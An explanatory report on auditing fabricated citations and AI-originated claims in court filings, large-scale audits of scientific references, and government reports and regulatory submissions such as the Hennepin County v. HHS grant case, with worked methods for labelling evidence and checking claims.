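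An invented court case is usually better evidence of AI than a suspicious writing style, but the filer may not be the one who used AI. Someone who copied the citation from a colleague's brief or a website can truthfully deny having used a chatbot, even if the citation originally came from one.

Courts often infer AI use without an admission. Many entries in Charlotin's database list the AI tool only as "Implied". In *Jones v. Simploy* (2024), a Missouri court gave a self-represented litigant "the benefit of the doubt" by suspecting AI instead of a deliberate attempt to mislead. Other judges do not draw that inference. A Texas court wrote in the same year that it could not tell whether a litigant named Byrd had used ChatGPT for his garbled citations.

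Many courts don't need to decide whether AI produced a false citation. In 2024, Spain's Constitutional Court reprimanded a lawyer for citing 19 nonexistent decisions as the court's own. He blamed a database but offered no evidence. The court noted that AI, a badly organised database or plain invention could each explain the citations, and held that the lawyer had a duty to check them whatever their source.

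The Nebraska Supreme Court took the same approach in March 2026, writing in *Prososki v. Regan* that its analysis did not depend on whether a lawyer had used AI. The opinion, in a divorce appeal, lists 20 authorities that the husband's lawyer had cited wrongly or misquoted, including four fictitious cases. The lawyer denied using AI and blamed careless copying from Westlaw, a cracked laptop screen and filing the wrong draft. The court struck his brief, dismissed the appeal and referred him for possible discipline.

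The lawyer's account did not explain the errors well. Copying from Westlaw might produce a wrong volume number, but not quotations that appear nowhere in Nebraska law. Divorce.law, citing the Omaha television station WOWT, reports that he later admitted in an affidavit to drafting the brief with AI, and that the court suspended him indefinitely. But the court's March ruling called the brief only "potentially AI-generated". Nebraska Public Media's *Nebraska Supreme Court blasts AI-authored court filings, recommends discipline* (2026) omitted that qualification from its headline but kept it in the article. The headline may have been right about the brief, but it attributed a finding to the court that the court had not made.

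The same court faced a harder case, *State v. Smith*, on December 4, 2026. A lawyer's brief in a criminal appeal cited two fictitious cases. She accepted that they did not exist and that she had not checked them properly, but could not explain how they got into the brief. She said that "no generative artificial intelligence was used to write" that part of it. The court removed the citations and the arguments that relied on them, and referred her for possible discipline. It did not decide where the cases came from, according to Newsroom America's *THE CAT ANOMALY #22* (2026).

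Axis Intelligence's LLM Production Incident Tracker, a public list of AI failures, nevertheless included *Smith* among its 48 incidents and named generative AI as the system involved. The tracker's own rules exclude judgments that identify false citations without establishing their origin. The entry even reported the lawyer's denial accurately. Newsroom America could not determine whether a program or an editor had made the mistake, but notes that the tracker's automated check requires an exact quotation from the judgment, which can be accurate without supporting the entry's label.

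The lawyer's denial doesn't rule out that AI produced the two cases, since the lawyer in *Prososki* denied it too. An auditor can avoid the tracker's mistake by recording the evidence for AI use separately from the finding that a citation is false.

| Label | Evidence required | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Confirmed | A credible admission, or a saved log or draft that contains the false text | *Nuvola v. Wright* |
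| Inferred | No admission or record, but a court or adjudicator gives reasons for thinking AI the likeliest source | *Jones v. Simploy* |
| Not established | The claim is false, and nobody has determined where it came from | *State v. Smith* |
| Another source | Records show that the error came from something other than AI | The Van der Geer reference, left over from a template |

A detector's score alone should not move a document out of the third row. The score can justify asking the author for drafts or an explanation. The auditor can then test these, as the judges in *Fletcher* did when they searched the websites the lawyer had blamed.

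The auditor should also publish the count for each label. Macintosh Zheng gives a single figure, 82, for the Canadian decisions in which a court found or presumed AI use, so a reader can't tell how many rest on an admission or a record. If all 82 are right, AI was the source in 74% to 100% of the study's 111 decisions, depending on the 29 in which the courts left the question open.

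## Audits of published scientific papers

Researchers have checked millions of references in scientific papers, but nobody appears to have checked court filings on that scale. The two largest audits came out in May 2026, and each covered about 2.5 million papers. Zhenyue Zhao of Cornell University and five colleagues measured how much the share of references matching no known work had risen since ChatGPT's release. Maxim Topaz of Columbia University and four colleagues, writing in *The Lancet*, identified individual fabricated references. Both teams examined PubMed Central, a free archive of biomedical journal articles, but the rate Zhao's team reported there is about 65 times the rate Topaz's team reported.

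### Measuring the rise in unmatched references

In *LLM hallucinations in the wild*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) collected 111 million references from four archives. Three of the archives hold preprints and working papers, which authors post before peer review.

| Archive | Papers | References | Excess unmatched references by August 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| arXiv (mainly mathematics, physics and computer science) | 1,465,145 | 44.1 million | 0.39% |
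| bioRxiv (biology) | 261,928 | 21.2 million | 0.21% |
| SSRN (social sciences, law and humanities) | 421,698 | 26.8 million | 1.91% |
| PubMed Central (a 10% random sample) | 374,807 | 19.2 million | 0.27% |

The matching had four steps:

1. A program extracted the title from each reference and searched for it in Semantic Scholar and OpenAlex, two large databases of scholarly works. It found 95.1% of the references.
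2. A small language model, GPT-4o-mini, removed entries that did not look like academic references. That left 2.33% unmatched.
3. The team extracted the remaining titles again, more carefully, and repeated the search, which left 1.54%.
4. The team looked up the rest in Google Scholar. They accepted a reference if Google Scholar had a clear match or showed that several papers had cited a work with the same title.

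Some of the references left at the end are real works that the databases lack or that the program misread. Zhao and colleagues did not try to sort these from the fabrications. They reasoned that such failures also happened before ChatGPT, when the unmatched rate was fairly stable, and subtracted that earlier rate:

h(t) = u(t) − b

u(t) is the share of references in month t that match nothing, b is the baseline rate, and h(t) is the excess. Suppose 0.40% of references were unmatched before ChatGPT and 0.67% are now. The excess is 0.27%, which the method attributes to AI.

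As with the word counts in peer reviews, an estimate for a whole archive can't show whether any one paper contains AI-generated references. In this example, only 40% of the unmatched references (0.27 of every 0.67) belong to the excess. When Zhao and colleagues compared researchers who wrote affected papers with other researchers, they gave each unmatched reference a probability of being AI-generated based on its date.

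The estimate of 146,932 hallucinated references in 2025 is partly a projection, based on the assumption that the trends up to August continued to the end of the year. For August alone, the estimates add up to about 12,700, of which 8,140 are in PubMed Central. SSRN has by far the highest rate but contributes only 767, because it is much smaller.

### What could distort the baseline

The subtraction works only if ordinary matching failures stay as common as they were before 2023. Several things could change that.

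Databases take time to add new works. By the time of the audit, they'd had years to index the works cited in a 2020 paper, but perhaps only months to index some of those cited in a 2025 paper. This delay would raise the share of unmatched references in the latest months even if nobody had invented any. It does not explain well a rise that began in 2023 and steepened in mid-2024, but it could inflate the final figures. An auditor can test for it by repeating the comparison using only references to works supposedly at least three years old.

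Unmatched references can also become more common when more of an archive's papers come from fields that cite local reports or books in other languages. Comparing each field with its own past avoids most of this problem.

Other changes would hide fabrications. If authors now use software to tidy their reference lists, ordinary failures are probably rarer, and subtracting the old baseline would undercount fabrications. Google Scholar also has a growing number of entries for works that exist only in other papers' reference lists. Under the fourth step, a fabricated reference that several authors have copied can count as real, as the Van der Geer template reference probably would. For any work supposedly published before 2022, it would be safer to check a copy of a database saved that year.

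Paper mills, businesses that sell fake research papers, could also cause a rise in unmatched references by inventing more of them. But the excess is higher in arXiv subfields whose abstracts show more signs of AI writing (a correlation of 0.44), and papers with stronger signs also have more unmatched references. AI is the most likely main cause, although neither pattern shows where any particular reference came from.

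### Identifying individual fabricated references

The *Lancet* audit covered PubMed Central's Open Access subset from January 1, 2023 to February 18, 2026. According to HealthDay (2026), the subset contained 2,471,758 papers with 125.6 million references. The team checked only the 97.1 million that carried a PMID, PubMed's record number. Badalova and Mayr describe the eligible references as those with a DOI or a PubMed number, but HealthDay mentions only PMIDs.

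A program compared each reference with the record its number led to. If the details did not match, the program searched for the cited title in PubMed, Crossref, OpenAlex and Google Scholar. A real work with the wrong number counted as a "reference error", and a work found in none of the databases counted as fabricated, according to Practical Neurology's *Investigators Find Rising Rate of Fabricated Citations in Biomedical Literature* (2026). The team also used AI to set aside harmless differences such as shortened titles, according to Retraction Watch's *One in 277 PubMed-indexed papers in 2026 shows fabricated references, says analysis*.

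The audit found 4,046 fabricated references in 2,810 papers. The share of papers containing at least one rose about tenfold, from one in 2,828 in 2023 to one in 458 in 2025 and one in 277 in the first seven weeks of 2026. Columbia Nursing's *Nearly 3,000 peer-reviewed medical papers have fake citations* describes the growth as more than twelvefold because it counts references instead of papers. Fabricated references rose from about four per 10,000 papers in 2023 to 57 in early 2026.

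The team measured the program's precision (how many of its flags were correct) but not its sensitivity (how many of the fabrications it caught). The audit also has no data from before ChatGPT, but the rate it found was flat throughout 2023 and climbed from mid-2024, when Zhao and colleagues found their steepest rise. Because the two teams used different methods and found the same turning point, a fault in one team's program is unlikely to explain either rise.

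### Why the two rates for PubMed Central differ

Dividing 4,046 by 97.1 million gives one fabricated reference in 24,000. Zhao and colleagues' 0.27% is one in 370.

| Result for PubMed Central | Per 100,000 references |
|---|---|
| *Lancet* audit, whole period | 4 |
| *Lancet* audit, last quarter of 2025 | 13 |
| Zhao and colleagues, August 2025 | 270 |

Part of the gap arises because the *Lancet* average includes 2023, when fabrications were still rare, while the 0.27% covers a single recent month. In the last quarter of 2025, the *Lancet* audit found 51.3 fabricated references per 10,000 papers. With about 39 eligible references per paper, that is 13 per 100,000 references. Comparing similar dates cuts the gap from 65-fold to about 20-fold.

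The PMID rule could explain most of what remains. PubMed assigns PMIDs only to real records, so an invented reference can have one only if the PMID belongs to another work or is itself made up. An auditor would therefore expect most of the fabrications to be among the 23% of references that the *Lancet* team left out.

Ten thousand papers in the *Lancet* audit contain about 508,000 references, including 115,000 that were excluded because they have no PMID. If 0.27% of all 508,000 were fabricated, there would be about 1,370 fabrications, but the audit's recent rate accounts for only 51 of them. The excluded references could account for the other 1,320 if about 1.1% of them were fabricated, which is a high rate but lower than the excess on SSRN. Nobody appears to have published a check of the excluded references. A random sample of 1,000 from late 2025 would be a good start. It should contain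 about 11 fabrications if the excluded references explain the gap. If it contained none, the rule of three would put the rate below 0.3%.

The two teams also required different evidence. The *Lancet* team counted a reference only after its program had failed to find that work, and its filters may have discarded some fabricated references. Zhao and colleagues counted everything above the baseline, which may include real works that the databases had not yet indexed. Both differences widen the gap between the two estimates. Zhao and colleagues' subtraction of a baseline does not widen it, because subtracting the 2023 rate from the *Lancet* figure would only lower that figure from 51 to about 47 per 10,000 papers.

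Differences in how the two teams defined fabrication explain less, because both relied on the title. Neither would normally count a chimeric reference that credits a real title to the wrong authors. One such reference, from the computing education study by Denny and colleagues, gives the correct DOI for the real paper "Programming Is Hard – Or at Least It Used to Be" but credits it to three prominent scholars who did not write it. Of the 30 fabricated references in that study, 17 combined a real title with false details, so both large audits would probably have missed more than half of them.

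The true rate for PubMed Central in late 2025 is therefore uncertain by a factor of about 20, and which figure to use depends on the purpose. A publisher that wants to correct its papers needs the *Lancet* list, because it identifies specific references. Publishers had acted on very few of those references by the time of the audit. Zhao and colleagues' excess, which covers references with and without identifiers, is better for comparing fields or tracking growth, but it doesn't identify which papers need correcting.

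The choice also affects the sample size. The discovery sample of 829 papers, based on a rate of one in 277, is probably larger than necessary because that rate excludes references without a PMID. Zhao and colleagues found that the share of papers with at least one unmatched reference rose by 2 to 23 percentage points, depending on the archive. If at least 2% of papers contain a fabricated reference, 149 papers are enough.

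### Smaller audits with checking by hand

The smaller audits covered fewer fields, but people looked at the suspicious references. In *HalluCitation Matters*, Sakai, Kamigaito and Watanabe examined all 17,842 papers from the 2024 and 2025 meetings of ACL, NAACL and EMNLP, the main conferences on language processing. Their program checked references that mentioned these conferences or arXiv and flagged any whose title was less than 90% similar to every title in its databases. It flagged 4,104 references in 2,950 papers. The researchers then checked each paper's flagged references by hand, stopping at the first fabrication.

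The researchers confirmed fabrications in 295 papers, a tenth of those flagged. Twenty were from 2024 (0.28% of that year's papers) and 275 were from 2025 (2.59%). The latest meeting, EMNLP 2025, had the highest rate, at 3.7%. The true rates are probably higher, because the researchers gave authors the benefit of the doubt and skipped references to most other publications.

These results also allow a rough test of the baseline method. The share of papers with a flagged reference rose from 14.3% in 2024 to 18.1% in 2025, an increase of 3.8 percentage points, while the share with a confirmed fabrication rose by 2.3 points. Subtracting the 2024 flag rate from the 2025 rate would therefore have given an estimate of about the right size, though too high. The estimate would have been wrong by a factor of seven if every 2025 flag had been treated as a fabrication. The difference between 3.8 and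 2.3 may partly reflect the researchers' caution. The 2025 papers also had slightly longer reference lists, which gave the program more chances to make mistakes.

*GhostCite* covers more years. Its program checked 2.2 million references in 56,381 papers from eight AI and computer security venues and flagged 2,530 references. People confirmed that 739 of these, in 604 papers, were invalid. An average of 0.89% of papers had an invalid reference in 2020–2024, compared with 1.61% in 2025. The increase of 0.72 points is better evidence about AI than the 1.61%, because several of the earlier years predate ChatGPT. It is a conservative estimate, since the earlier average also includes 2023 and 2024, when ChatGPT was available.

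Denny and colleagues looked at 113,588 references in 5,225 computing education papers published since 2021. They checked 464 candidates by hand and confirmed 30 fabricated references in 14 papers, all from 2025 or 2026. At the field's largest conference, the SIGCSE Technical Symposium, the number of fabricated references rose from three in 2025 to 17 in 2026, when 2.3% of papers contained at least one. Of the 73,968 references that matched nothing in the publisher's own library, they considered only the 904 that seemed to cite a computing education venue, so they would have missed a reference to an invented psychology paper.

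### NeurIPS and ICLR

The best-known checks of AI conference papers come from the vendor GPTZero. *GPTZero finds 100 new hallucinations in NeurIPS 2025 accepted papers*, by Shmatko, Adam and colleagues, reports on a scan of 4,841 of the 5,290 papers that NeurIPS accepted for 2025. GPTZero published 100 references that its staff had confirmed as fabricated. The report gives the number of affected papers as 51 in one place and 53 in another, or about 1% of those scanned.

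That 1% is a minimum, because the company says it found hundreds of fabrications and published only 100. *Compound Deception in Elite Peer Review* (Ansari, 2026) also reports about 1%, but it uses the same 100 references, so it does not independently confirm the count.

Many of the examples are hard to dispute. One reference lists its authors as "John Doe and Jane Smith", and another as "Firstname Lastname and Others", with a note that its web address is "to be updated". These look like placeholders that a chatbot or a careless author could have left behind. The company's definition is also broad enough to include a real paper cited with two authors missing and one added, which a person might do by mistake. After publication, one paper's authors replied that they had meant to cite a real work with the same first author but a different title. The printed reference was still false, but their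 reply shows why an auditor should contact authors before deciding the cause.

GPTZero also has a commercial interest in the results. It ends its report by promoting its checker, which it says catches 99 of every 100 flawed citations. In the CiteAudit test, the checker caught 72.4% of fakes. Readers can look up the 100 published references, so the company's commercial interest casts more doubt on its accuracy claims than on its examples.

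Russinovich and colleagues give a much higher figure. They found at least two likely fabrications in about one in 20 papers at NeurIPS and at USENIX Security, a leading security conference, in 2025. They counted references with substantially wrong author lists, which *GhostCite* did not look for, and they reported every likely case instead of a selection. But the figure depends on how well their program, RefChecker, removes false alarms when it searches the web a second time. In Badalova and Mayr's small test, RefChecker flagged half of the sound references.

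For ICLR 2026, GPTZero checked papers still under review. Esau, Shmatko and colleagues report in *GPTZero finds over 50 new hallucinations in ICLR 2026 submissions* that 50 of 300 submissions (17%) contained at least one obvious fabrication. If the 300 were a random sample, about 3,300 of the 20,000 submissions would be affected, but the company predicted only that it would find hundreds. The 17% is not comparable with the 1% from NeurIPS, because the NeurIPS papers had already passed review. Neither figure should serve as a prevalence estimate for AI research.

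### Spread thinly or concentrated in a few papers

Zhao and colleagues tested whether a few careless authors were responsible for most of the rise. They grouped papers by the share of their references that matched nothing. The share of papers with at least half of their references unmatched rose by 0.02 percentage points in PubMed Central and 2 points on SSRN, while the share with a tenth or less unmatched rose by 1.4 and 7.4 points. Zhao and colleagues conclude that fabricated references are spread thinly across many papers.

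By contrast, 11 of the 13 fabrications in İlter's 50 survey papers were in two papers. The other small audits also found a few papers with many fabrications. One paper contained seven of the 30 fabrications in the computing education audit, and one NeurIPS paper contained 13 of the 100 that GPTZero found.

The two findings are compatible. A paper with five invented references in a list of 60 falls into Zhao and colleagues' lowest group, because 5 out of 60 is about 8%. Their figures suggest that affected papers often contain several invented references. SSRN papers list about 64 references on average, so an excess of 1.91% is about 1.2 extra unmatched references per paper. The share of papers with any unmatched reference rose by no more than 23 percentage points, which implies roughly five extra unmatched references for each additional affected paper. This estimate is approximate because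 some of the extra references are probably in papers that already had an unmatched one.

The *Lancet* audit found less clustering. About 91% of its affected papers had one or two fabricated references, and 246 papers had three or more. Based on the published totals, those 246 papers (9% of those affected) contain between 18% and 37% of all the fabrications. Including or missing one such paper has little effect on the overall rate in an archive of millions, but it can change the rate per reference severalfold in a sample of 50. A small audit should therefore also report the share of papers affected.

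Clustering also affects which papers to read first. In the ACL audit, 77 papers had four or more flagged references, and 59 of those contained a fabrication. Checking only those papers would be efficient, but it would find just a fifth of the 295 affected papers. Another 123 were among the 2,256 papers with a single flag, where the researchers had to check about 18 papers for each affected one they found.

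### What moderation and peer review let through

Moderators at arXiv check whether a submission is suitable for the site but do not systematically check its references. Zhao and colleagues obtained 30,981 manuscripts that the moderators had rejected. In these, 2.2% of references were hallucinated by August 2025, 4.5 times the rate in accepted manuscripts. Because moderators accept most submissions, an estimated 78.8% of non-existent references still appeared in accepted manuscripts.

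If the two figures describe the same months, the moderators did better than chance, since rejected manuscripts contained about 6% of all references but 21% of the non-existent ones. The moderators were not looking for fabrications, so the most likely reason is that papers with invented references tend to have other faults too. The figures predate arXiv's proposal, reported by Denny and colleagues, to impose lengthy bans on authors who submit fabricated references.

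To test whether journals catch hallucinated references, Zhao and colleagues traced 2,241 bioRxiv preprints with unmatched references to their published versions in PubMed Central. They found that 85.3% of the hallucinated references remained. The other 14.7% may have disappeared without reviewers or editors noticing them, since authors often cut or replace references when revising.

The 85.3% covers only papers that journals accepted. If journals reject papers with fabricated references more often, as arXiv does, the figure understates how many of these papers they keep out. But a rejected author can submit the same paper elsewhere. Multiplying the two percentages would not give a valid estimate of how many fabrications survive both checks, because they come from different archives and different groups of papers.

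These results are consistent with a survey of 97 researchers for *GhostCite*, in which 76.7% of reviewers said they did not check references thoroughly and 41.5% of authors admitted copying reference entries without checking them.

Careful checks after acceptance can catch what reviewers miss. Badalova and Mayr report that ACL's final checks in 2026 found references to non-existent works in more than 100 accepted papers. A journal's reputation is a less reliable safeguard. In PubMed Central, rates of hallucinated references were markedly lower in the most influential tenth of journals and higher in the least influential tenth, but rates in between ranged from 0.11% to 0.24% with no clear pattern. An auditor who looked only at obscure journals would miss many affected papers.

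## Auditing regulatory submissions and government reports

References in scientific papers mostly lead to other papers, but government reports cite almost any kind of source. One page of *ENISA Threat Landscape 2025* (Boutemeur, Lella and colleagues, 2025), a survey of cyberattacks by the European Union's cybersecurity agency, cites security companies' blogs, a technology news site and an Italian local newspaper's story about a transport company's ticketing system. No common index covers such sources, so the checker often has to open each link. A dead link is little evidence that the source never existed, because real pages often disappear. The Pew Research Center reported in 2024 that 8% of web pages from 2023 and 38% of those from 2013 were gone by October 2023.

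Companies may also base a filing on trade secrets, patient records or a commercial model that only the regulator can see. Many other claims have no cited source. For example, the executive summary of ENISA's report has no footnote for its statement that AI-supported phishing reportedly made up more than 80% of social engineering worldwide.

### *Hennepin County v. HHS*

The best-documented case is a lawsuit about American grants for preventing teenage pregnancy. Congress has funded these grants since 2010. Three-quarters of the money (Tier 1) is for repeating programmes "proven effective through rigorous evaluation", and the rest (Tier 2) is for testing new ones. On June 23, 2026, the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) invited applications in two notices that required recipients to teach abstinence and "body literacy", its term for knowing how a healthy body works. Three days later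 HHS ended most of the existing grants. Hennepin County in Minnesota, King County in Washington State, a Planned Parenthood affiliate and a sex-education organisation sued.

The notices cited seven articles. A legal assistant for the plaintiffs tried to find them on July 4, and Kate Talmor, one of the plaintiffs' lawyers, read the studies and swore to the results. Talmor's declaration, part of Democracy Forward's *Plaintiffs' Motion for 5 U.S.C. § 705 Stay and Preliminary Injunction* (2026), describes the search. The assistant first pasted each author, title and journal into Google, which produced exact matches for two articles. For the other five, she opened the journal issue or online library where the article should have been, then searched the authors' CVs, websites, PubMed pages and Google Scholar profiles.

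| Article that HHS cited | What the assistant found |
|---|---|
| Hall and others on unintended pregnancy, *American Journal of Public Health*, 2012, pages 1–8 | The issue has no such article, and its print pages start at 388. Hall's CV does not list it. |
| Klaus on abstinence and fertility awareness, Life Issues Institute, 2004 | It is not in the institute's online library or on the PubMed page of a doctor named Hanna Klaus. |
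| Polis and Zabin, "Missed Conception", *Contraception*, 2012 | It is not in the issue. The same two authors wrote an article with a similar title for another journal. |
| Manhart and others on overlapping sexual partners among adolescents, *American Journal of Public Health*, 2011 | It is not in the issue. Manhart wrote a similar article for another journal, about adults aged 18 to 39. |
| Sinai and others on fertility awareness methods, *Journal of Midwifery & Women's Health*, 2012 | It is not in the issue. Sinai wrote an article with a similar title for another journal. |
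| O'Donnell on the definition of health promotion, 2009 | Exact match |
| Hebert-Beirne and others on a pelvic health curriculum, 2017 | Exact match |

The evidence against the Hall article is strong, because an article on pages 1–8 could not have appeared in an issue that starts at page 388. The evidence against the Klaus article is weaker, because a small institute's online library may not list everything it published in 2004. Under the court protocol, an auditor would record it as impossible to check until the institute confirmed that the article did not exist.

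The errors were concentrated in the notice that most needed evidence. Five of the six articles in the Tier 1 notice were faulty, compared with two of the four in the Tier 2 notice. (Some articles appeared in both.)

Correcting the false references would not have helped HHS much, because the real articles cover different subjects. According to the plaintiffs' brief, published by Public Citizen (2026), HHS cited the Manhart article on adolescents' sexual decisions, but the real one is about sexually transmitted infections in adults. HHS cited Sinai for the claim that girls who receive body literacy education are more likely to remain abstinent, but the real article reviews how well various family-planning methods work. The plaintiffs argued that this pattern of errors made it reasonable to infer that HHS had used AI to draft the notices.

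In his August 19 *Memorandum Opinion* (U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia, 2026), Judge Christopher Cooper wrote that the studies appeared either not to exist or not to support HHS's claims, which he called "a hallmark of AI-generated citations". He did not find that HHS had used AI, so an auditor should label AI origin as inferred at most.

The missing evidence mattered because of the Administrative Procedure Act, which governs how federal agencies make decisions. A court can set aside a policy if the agency's explanation contradicts the evidence the agency had. The court considers only the reasons the agency gave at the time, so HHS could not defend the policy with better studies found after the plaintiffs sued. For Tier 1, Congress had also required proof that a programme worked, and HHS acknowledged in its own notice a "near absence" of educational standards for body literacy.

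Cooper concluded that the policy was probably arbitrary and capricious, partly because of the citations. He also found several requirements too vague to follow, and HHS had not explained why every programme should teach abstinence, which Congress already funds separately. He might well have blocked the policy even if all seven citations had been sound.

The ruling is also preliminary. Cooper (2026), in *Order on Plaintiffs' Motion for Preliminary Injunction*, barred HHS from carrying out the policy while the suit continues, but declined to restore the grants HHS had already ended because a different court may have to decide that question. Georgetown Law's case tracker lists further filings up to September 16 about whether the government must hold the money.

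Accounts of the case contain errors of their own. Crosscheck's *The Footnotes Were the New Part* (2026) reports that the judge "found" HHS had built its policy on non-existent citations, but he wrote only that some studies appeared not to exist. It also attributes a sentence to the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court, when the opinion quotes it from the Ninth Circuit. The opinion itself once cites volume 141 of the federal statutes instead of volume 140, a mistake that would count as a typing error under the court protocol.

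### Four government reports

Researchers at Westfälische Hochschule, a German university of applied sciences, found the errors in ENISA's report and in a second one the agency published in November 2025. According to heise online's *EU cyber agency secretly uses AI for reports*, they thought some passages sounded inconclusive and clicked on the source links. In one report, 26 of the 492 footnotes were wrong.

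That is 5.3%, which is no higher than the share of ordinary web pages that Pew found had disappeared within a year. The wording of the links was stronger evidence. One supposedly led to a Microsoft page about a Russian hacking group and contained the name "APT29", but Microsoft calls the group Midnight Blizzard and would probably have used that name in a genuine address. An auditor can look for the same kind of mismatch in other dead links, and can search the Internet Archive for a copy of the page from around the report's date. A copy shows that the page was real, but a page with no copy may still have existed, because the archive doesn't save everything.

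ENISA told the magazine *Der Spiegel* that human errors had occurred and that it had used AI for "minor editorial revisions". The corrected report's change log contains only the words "References edited", once for December 2025 and once for January 2026. For the November report, ENISA (2025) describes the changes as corrections to "some broken links and typos". Neither note identifies which footnotes changed, so an auditor would have to compare the old and new versions line by line.

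The agency's next annual report has a more useful statement. ENISA (2026) writes that it used AI only to help collect and process data, that experts checked the results, and that every reference was accessible at publication. An auditor can test the last claim by opening the links soon afterward, although an accessible page may not support the sentence that cites it.

South Africa's government withdrew its draft policy on AI after journalists found that at least six of the draft's 67 academic citations were fabricated, according to Tech Policy Press' *The Next National Security Challenge Is Research Integrity*.

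Journalists also did the checking in the United States after the White House published its "Make America Healthy Again" report on children's health in May 2025. The news site NOTUS found seven cited sources that did not appear to exist, partly by asking the supposed authors. The Washington Post found dead links in at least 21 of the report's 522 footnotes, according to HealthDay (2026). The Post also found "oaicite" markers, which suggest that ChatGPT was used. HHS corrected the report and called the problems minor citation and formatting errors.

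The fourth report, which the consulting firm Deloitte wrote for the Australian government, had false, AI-generated footnotes, according to The Decoder's *KI-Halluzinationen*. The Associated Press reported in October 2025 that the government had paid about A$440,000 for the report, which reviewed a computer system that penalises welfare recipients. Chris Rudge, a researcher in health and welfare law at the University of Sydney, became suspicious when he saw a book attributed to a colleague on a subject outside her field. He found up to 20 errors, and the report contained an invented quotation from a court judgment. Deloitte agreed to repay the last instalment of its fee. The revised version disclosed that the firm had used an OpenAI model, and the department said the recommendations had not changed.

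These cases don't show which government is most careless. The ENISA figure counts incorrect footnotes of any kind, the South African figure counts fabricated citations, and the American figure of 21 counts dead links. All four reports were also noticed because a reader was already suspicious. Nobody appears to have published a check of a random sample of government reports, though a ministry could do one from its own list of publications. For consultants' reports, a register of government contracts would be a better list to sample from, because it should include work the government paid for but never published.

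### Documents filed with regulators

No audit of regulatory submissions for AI-originated claims appears to have been published. The known errors come from individual cases, and the best-documented are bid protests, in which a company challenges the award of a federal contract. GAO, the congressional audit office, decides many of these protests. In May 2025 it warned Raven Investigations & Security Consulting, which had cited non-existent decisions. In September it dismissed a protest by another company, Oready, for the same reason.

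GAO can check such citations quickly because protesters mostly cite its own earlier decisions, which it publishes with file numbers. An outsider can't easily audit the protests, because GAO publishes its decisions but usually not the filings. A count based on the decisions would have the same gaps as the counts of court cases.

Public comments on proposed federal rules are easy to obtain because agencies post most of them online. The largest known investigation of comments predates ChatGPT. In 2021 New York's attorney general reported that nearly 18 million of the 22 million comments on a plan to repeal internet regulations were fake. The investigators checked whether the people named had sent the comments. An auditor looking for AI-originated claims would need to check the claims themselves, because a real person can sincerely cite a study that a chatbot invented. The auditor could start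 with the comments that the agency relied on in its final rule, where a false claim could do the most harm. Identical comments from a campaign should count as one cluster, since they all contain the same errors.

Anyone can look up the earlier patents cited in a patent application by their numbers. Experiments are harder to check because American rules allow "prophetic examples", which describe the expected results of experiments that nobody has performed. Applicants must not present these examples as completed work, so they should not write them in the past tense. An auditor who ignored these rules would record many lawful predictions as fabrications.

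When an electricity company asks to raise its prices, the decision often depends on spreadsheets of costs and expected demand. State utility commissions usually publish the written testimony but may keep the spreadsheets confidential. Consumer advocates who take part in the case can often see them after signing a confidentiality agreement, so they can repeat the calculations more easily than an outsider can.

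Of these records, drug applications are the least accessible to outsiders but among the most accessible to the regulator. The U.S. Food and Drug Administration (FDA) receives data on individual patients, and its statisticians can rerun a company's analysis. The public sees only parts of the record, mainly the FDA's own reviews, which are released after it approves a drug. An audit should include those reviews too, because CNN reported in July 2025 that FDA employees had seen Elsa, the agency's AI assistant, invent studies.

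### Claims without citations

A University of Hawaii report on electricity, withdrawn in July 2026, contained a different kind of error, a price trend that AI had reversed. Confirming that the report's sources exist would not expose such an error, because a real table with the right title, date and link can still contradict the text.

A misread table can reverse a report's recommendation. Suppose a utility commission is considering an $11 million insulation programme that would save 25 million kilowatt-hours of electricity. The source table lists the price per kilowatt-hour with the latest year first: 45 cents in 2025, 43 in 2024 and 40 in 2023. An AI system reads the columns from left to right and writes that prices fell by 11% to 40 cents. At that price the savings are worth $10 million, so the report recommends rejecting the programme. At the current price of 45 cents, they are worth $11.25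 million, more than the programme costs.

An auditor can find errors like this by working backwards from the decision:

1. The auditor writes down the decision and the conclusions that led to it.
2. For each conclusion, the auditor lists the claims it depends on, whether or not they have footnotes.
3. The auditor calculates how far each figure would have to change to alter the conclusion.
4. A checker traces each claim to the original data and records the table, row, year and unit.
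5. The checker repeats the calculation without looking at the report's answer, then compares the two. The direction of change, the period and the population have to match as well as the number.
6. The checker marks each claim as reproduced, wrong or impossible to check.
7. The auditor draws a random sample of the remaining claims and treats them the same way.

For the insulation report, the third step gives these results:

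| Claim | Report's figure | Figure at which the recommendation changes |
|---|---|---|
| Price of electricity | 40 cents | 44 cents |
| Electricity saved | 25 million kilowatt-hours | 27.5 million kilowatt-hours |
| Cost of the programme | $11 million | $10 million |

An error of about 10% in any of the three could reverse the recommendation, so the checker should trace them all. If the programme had cost $30 million, the price error would not have changed the outcome, though the report would still need correcting.

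Officials said the corrections to the American health report and the Deloitte report did not affect the substance. An auditor could test this with the same steps, removing each false source and seeing which conclusions lose their support.

A correct number may still not support the claim attached to it. In their brief, the plaintiffs in the *Hennepin* case call the grant programme an enormous success and note that the teenage birth rate fell by 68% between 2007 and 2023. Federal statistics give 41.5 births per 1,000 girls aged 15 to 19 in 2007 and 13.1 in 2023:

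(41.5 − 13.1) / 41.5 = 68.4%

The figure is right, but the programme began in 2010, when the rate was already down to 34.2. The rate has fallen 62% since then, and other factors may have caused much of that fall. A checker should mark the percentage as reproduced and judge the claim about the programme's success separately.

Even without the data, a checker can sometimes test a report's arithmetic. Boutemeur and colleagues divide threats into categories, with 42.4% involving mobile devices, 27.3% the web, 18.2% industrial technology and 10.6% supply chains. These percentages match 28, 18, 12 and 7 out of 66. The full report covers 4,875 incidents, but this ranking may be based on only 66 cases. An auditor should ask ENISA for the total before relying on the percentages, though a total of 66 wouldn't make them wrong or suggest that AI produced them. The GRIM test, which Nick Brown and James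 Heathers devised for psychology papers, uses similar arithmetic to find impossible results. For example, no whole number of people in a group of 30 makes 42.4%.

If the data are confidential, the auditor can write a program that the company or agency runs, so that the auditor sees only the results. The program should also calculate a few totals that have already appeared elsewhere, to show that the company or agency used the right data. A regulator could instead appoint a checker who signs a confidentiality agreement. If neither is possible, the auditor counts the claim as impossible to check and includes it in the range of possible error rates.

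The auditor needs a list of claims before drawing the random sample in the last step. One workable rule is to count each number, each comparison and each statement of cause as a separate claim. "Prices fell by 11% because demand dropped" contains three claims: the size of the change, its direction and its cause. A program can pick out sentences that contain digits or words such as "rose", "most" and "because". A person should also read some pages in full to see how many claims the program missed.

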